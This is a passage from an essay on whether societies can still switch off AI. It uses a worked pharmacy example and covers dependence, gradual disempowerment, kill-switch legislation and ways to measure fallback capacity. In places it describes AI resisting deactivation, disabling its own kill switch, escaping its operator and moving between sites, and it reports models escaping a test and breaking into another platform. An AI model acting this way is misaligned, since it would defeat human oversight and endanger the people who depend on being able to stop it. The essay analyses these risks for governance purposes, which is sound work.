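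3. *Systems come to rely on each other.* Doctors start dictating prescriptions, because the pharmacies' AI can turn a recording into an order. The wholesaler plans its deliveries from the AI's forecasts. A pharmacy that rehired its old staff would still have no written prescriptions and no reliable deliveries.
4. *Switching off now harms people, who resist it.* Patients would miss their medicines and pharmacies would lose income, so both have good reason to oppose even a short trial.
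5. *The option is gone, although nobody chose to give it up.*

Step 2 makes sense for each pharmacy. Suppose the AI is off for ten days once every 20 years, which costs a pharmacy £30,000 in lost profit. That averages £1,500 a year, far less than the £20,000 for the staff. Patients can walk to another pharmacy if only one closes, but not if all 1,000 close together. The harm to patients might then come to £1 million per pharmacy, or an average of £50,000 a year. That makes the staff well worth their cost to the country, but the pharmacy pays for them and patients get most of the benefit. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the loss is remediable, because a regulator could require the fallback or pay for it.

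### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he describes six properties that make this harder.

| Property | Why it makes a system harder to switch off | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power or does damage before anyone can react | Building cautiously; faster shutdown of data centres would help a little |
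| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its harmful aims in time | Research into how models work inside |
| Robustness | It has many copies or parts, and someone has to find and stop each one | Sourbut knows of no clear remedy |
| Dependence | Other things that people value would fail with it | Avoiding reliance on unproven systems; planning to limit the harm |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection can deter or defeat an attempt to stop it | Better security; fewer weapons for it to seize |
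| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Controlling the computers and other resources it needs |

Enough of any one of these can make a system very hard to stop. Engineers want robustness because spare sites and copies kept elsewhere help an operator restart a system, but the same sites and copies give anyone trying to stop it more places to search.

Sourbut separates these mechanics from an AI's motives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) focuses mainly on motives: an advanced AI might resist deactivation because it could not achieve its objectives once it was off, and a superintelligent one might disable its own kill switch early on. If that is right, it is a serious problem, but solving it would not help the pharmacies, because they could still be unable to operate without an AI that accepted every instruction to shut down.

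Robustness and dependence can also arise sooner than the dangers that require an AI to have aims, because companies already have commercial reasons to build reliable products that customers rely on. Sourbut expected the first resistance to a shutdown to come from people who would suffer from it, and expected emotional dependence to matter as much as economic dependence. The complaints that brought GPT-4o back fit this prediction, although they concerned only one model and OpenAI could have ignored them.

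He also asks who "we" are when people say we could unplug something. A company has managers who can order a stop, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has "no defined locus of authority". Even within one country, the people affected will disagree. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and firms whose income depends on AI, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence to it. A shutdown would then be a political fight between these two groups, in which the AI itself takes no part.

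People would also adapt to whatever the government did. In a *complex adaptive system*, many parts keep responding to each other and to attempts at control. A new road, for example, can fill up with drivers who would otherwise have stayed at home. A neural network is itself somewhat like this, because training adjusts all its weights together and can produce new behaviour that nobody can trace to one part. Once in use, the network also belongs to a larger system of users, suppliers and other programs. If a government banned the largest models, firms might combine several small ones or rent a foreign one, and employees might use personal accounts, as one US official did.

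Such systems often preserve themselves even if none of their members intends it, as government departments sometimes do by finding new work when their original task ends. The companies and customers around an AI model could therefore resist its removal even if the model has no wish to survive. The usual engineering remedies, duplicating parts and keeping them separate, don't solve this. Duplicates make the whole system harder to change, and parts that constantly react to each other are hard to separate. It would be better to keep a variety of systems so that they don't all share one fault, to expand from small systems that have proved safe, and to leave some systems unbuilt.

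A reasonable objection is that people usually get more than one attempt. Cities that failed to relieve congestion by building roads later tried charging drivers. But people can learn from repeated attempts only if they can recover from each failure, which is a reason to practise switching off AI systems before an emergency.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern from losing the ability to switch AI off to losing human influence in general. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because employers need workers, shops need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, these needs would fade, and strikes, boycotts and even votes would lose much of their force. States that live on oil revenue depend less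 on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less answerable to them, which gives some idea of the result. This could happen without any AI seeking power, if firms and countries that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. The number of people who could do the work if the AI were switched off can therefore shrink before the AI can do it well, for instance if students stop training as pharmacists because they read that AI will replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if the state paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They think the process could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody yet has a concrete,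 plausible plan for stopping it.

Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, the owners of capital would still receive income, and AI could invest it for them. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and few enough rivals to reach an agreement with. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its owners intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be an improvement.

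If Davidson is right, the only people who could still switch the systems off would be those who gained most from leaving them on, which would be little help to the pharmacies' patients.

In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies to objections of this kind by arguing that specialists in one field tend to rely on another field to solve the problem. They expect the state to regulate the economy, for example, or culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions weaken at once as they rely less on people. This is a fair reply to the point about income, since the owners of capital need a state that protects their property, but a weaker one to another of Davidson's points, that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. How useful that time is depends on how much of the fallback remains when people notice the problem.

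Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People threatened by new machines have often organised against them, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. This is a good argument against a smooth, uniform decline, but not good evidence that people can reverse one, because he acknowledges that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. Resistance seems more likely to work early, when protective rules can still save the skills that a fallback needs.

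*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. By that standard, the pharmacies' dependence on AI is reversible, since the country could train new staff in a few years. In an emergency, though, that would be too slow to help.

### The case that the option will survive

There are good reasons to doubt that step 2 will go as far as the argument requires. Rival models are close substitutes. If the pharmacies were split equally among five suppliers, one supplier's failure would close a fifth of them, and the rest could probably cope. Many suppliers also accept requests in similar formats, so changing models can be easy, as Kim found for the simplest programs.

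Owners who keep alternatives to their AI can get a better price from its supplier because they can leave. They also have reason to keep a fallback if the AI is unreliable. If the pharmacies' AI failed for a day seven times a year, at £3,000 a day, each pharmacy would lose £21,000 a year, so it would keep its backup staff for £20,000 a year even if no regulator required it. Owners are more likely to drop the fallback when the AI is very reliable, just as Google found that teams came to depend on its lock service, Chubby, because it rarely failed.

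Governments have also withdrawn large technologies, although Arthur's model implies that established technologies are hard to leave. Leaded petrol was once standard, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Under a treaty signed in 1987, most countries ended production of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan closed its nuclear reactors one by one, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and for almost two years from September 2013 it ran none.

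But those countries only replaced an ingredient. Motorists kept driving, on unleaded petrol, and people kept their refrigerators. Japan is a better comparison, since it did without the technology itself. It could do so because it still had gas, coal and oil power stations and people who knew how to run them. It also had to import a lot of expensive fuel and ask people to use less electricity. This is strong evidence that a country can give up something important when the older method is still in daily use, a condition that step 2 would remove.

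### Replacing one model and doing without all of them

Most of the case for the option's survival is about replacing one model with another, which may not help with a wider halt.

| What stops | Another model from the same supplier | A model from another supplier | People or ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, as with Fable 5 | Can take over | Can take over | Can take over |
| Everything from one supplier, as at the Pentagon | No help | Can take over | Can take over |
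| Everything from one country's suppliers | No help | Can take over if the supplier is in another country | Can take over |
| All AI models | No help | No help | Can take over |

Good substitutes for an AI model can even make it harder to shut down all the models at once. A pharmacy with contracts for two rival models has sensibly protected itself against the most common failures, so it has even less reason to keep staff who can work without either. It then becomes less able to operate if every model is turned off. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right, if one is describing the loss of a single model and the other the loss of all of them.

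How much this matters depends on how likely a wider halt is. Several models might have the same fault because of their training data, or rely on the same cloud provider when it fails. A new attack might work on all of them, or a government might order a halt. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is. With the pharmacy figures, keeping the staff is worth £20,000 a year if a ten-day halt of all the models would happen more than about once in 50 years. A cheaper fallback would be worth having even if such halts were rarer. For example, an ordinary program that looked up pairs of drugs in a list would miss some of what the AI catches, but it would prevent many of the worst mistakes without needing an AI model.

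### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Davidson's advice to respond to problems as they emerge is safe only if change stays fairly easy.

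Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Suppose a pharmacy compares two AI systems over ten years.

| | Saves over ten years | Cost of leaving at the end |
|---|---|---|
| System A, which replaces all the old records and procedures | £500,000 | £400,000 |
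| System B, which works alongside them | £400,000 | £50,000 |

A is £100,000 better if the pharmacy never has to leave, but B is £250,000 better if it does. A is the better choice only if the chance of leaving is below about 29%, and nobody knows that chance when the system is new. Collingridge's advice favours B unless there are good grounds for confidence.

A pharmacy that follows this advice and chooses B may lose customers to a cheaper competitor with A, so a rule for every pharmacy would work better than individual caution. Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients through mistakes it would have caught. But choosing B still means adopting AI, and Collingridge's advice doesn't require waiting until the effects are certain.

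### Proposals for a national or worldwide halt

Legislators have focused on the power to stop AI. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large developers would have to keep the ability to limit, slow or shut down their models, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps, in proportion, after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September senators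 blocked an attempt to speed up a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed emergency powers to close data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says the Commons version would also require data centre operators to hold regular emergency exercises and let them challenge an order in court. In September, the government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

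Critics object to both the cost and the risk of misuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicts that officials would be more likely to misuse the American power than to stop an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. Requiring proportionate orders and allowing court challenges would limit misuse, but the restrictions would stay in force while a company asked the department to reconsider. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, the head of a British cloud company says that Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already gives other countries an effective kill switch over it. He would gain if customers moved to British suppliers, but the Fable 5 order supports his claim, since it cut off users everywhere.

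Legal power to stop an AI system may not be enough to stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find it, and many small sites could host it because running a model takes far less computing than training one. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power is also unlikely to help if the AI can move elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order. The paper criticises current proposals because they settle who decides on a shutdown but neglect how anyone would carry it out.

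The proposals also include little about how people would manage afterwards. The American bill includes the most, because it would let officials require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That would help if one model were switched off, but an earlier version would be no use if the order covered every version. The British exercises would be more useful if the data centres' customers took part.

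Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use on demand. They want an eventual halt, but argue that even people who don't want one should want the ability to impose it. They concede that the Off Switch would be hard to build, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that secret facilities could undermine one.

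Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that broad limits would forgo benefits, so most proposals include a way for the agreement to end. Some would give each country a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A country could use its key as a weapon if withholding it also shut down a rival's hospitals. An agreement that stopped only the training of new models would avoid this and be much less disruptive, because hospitals and pharmacies could keep using the AI they already had. But it would not help if the danger came from models already in use, since those would keep running.

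### What to measure

The most direct measure of a country's ability to do without AI is the *time to revert* in each sector, which is the time from an order to stop using AI until the sector is doing its essential work without it. This measure is most informative when compared with how long people can wait, since three weeks might be tolerable for insurance claims but would be disastrous for insulin. More use of AI is not evidence that a country is losing this ability.

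A second measure is the share of users with a *working non-AI fallback*. To count, a user should have done real work without AI in the past year; a written plan isn't enough. A survey should separately count users whose only fallback is another model. The results for the pharmacies might look like this, using invented figures.

| | Now | In five years, if the option is disappearing | In five years, if it is surviving |
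|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies that use AI | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Users with a working non-AI fallback | 80% | 15% | 70% |
| Users whose only fallback is another model | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Time for a district to revert | 2 days | 5 weeks | 2 days |

The number of people training for the work each year would give an earlier warning, because it can fall before any pharmacy loses staff. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These track how much influence people have handed to AI, but a sector could leave most decisions to AI and still be able to return them to people within a day.

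A regulator could estimate the share of pharmacies with a working fallback by asking 100 of them, chosen at random, to work without AI for a day. If 60 managed, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%. To protect patients, the AI could keep checking in the background and raise an alarm only when staff missed something dangerous.

Testing pharmacies one at a time would overstate how well they could cope, because the doctors and the wholesaler would still be using their AI. The regulator would also need to test a whole district together, including doctors and deliveries, and measure how long it took to get medicines to patients. If the district's pharmacies refused because even one day without AI would be unsafe, the regulator would have learned that they could not cope with a real halt either.
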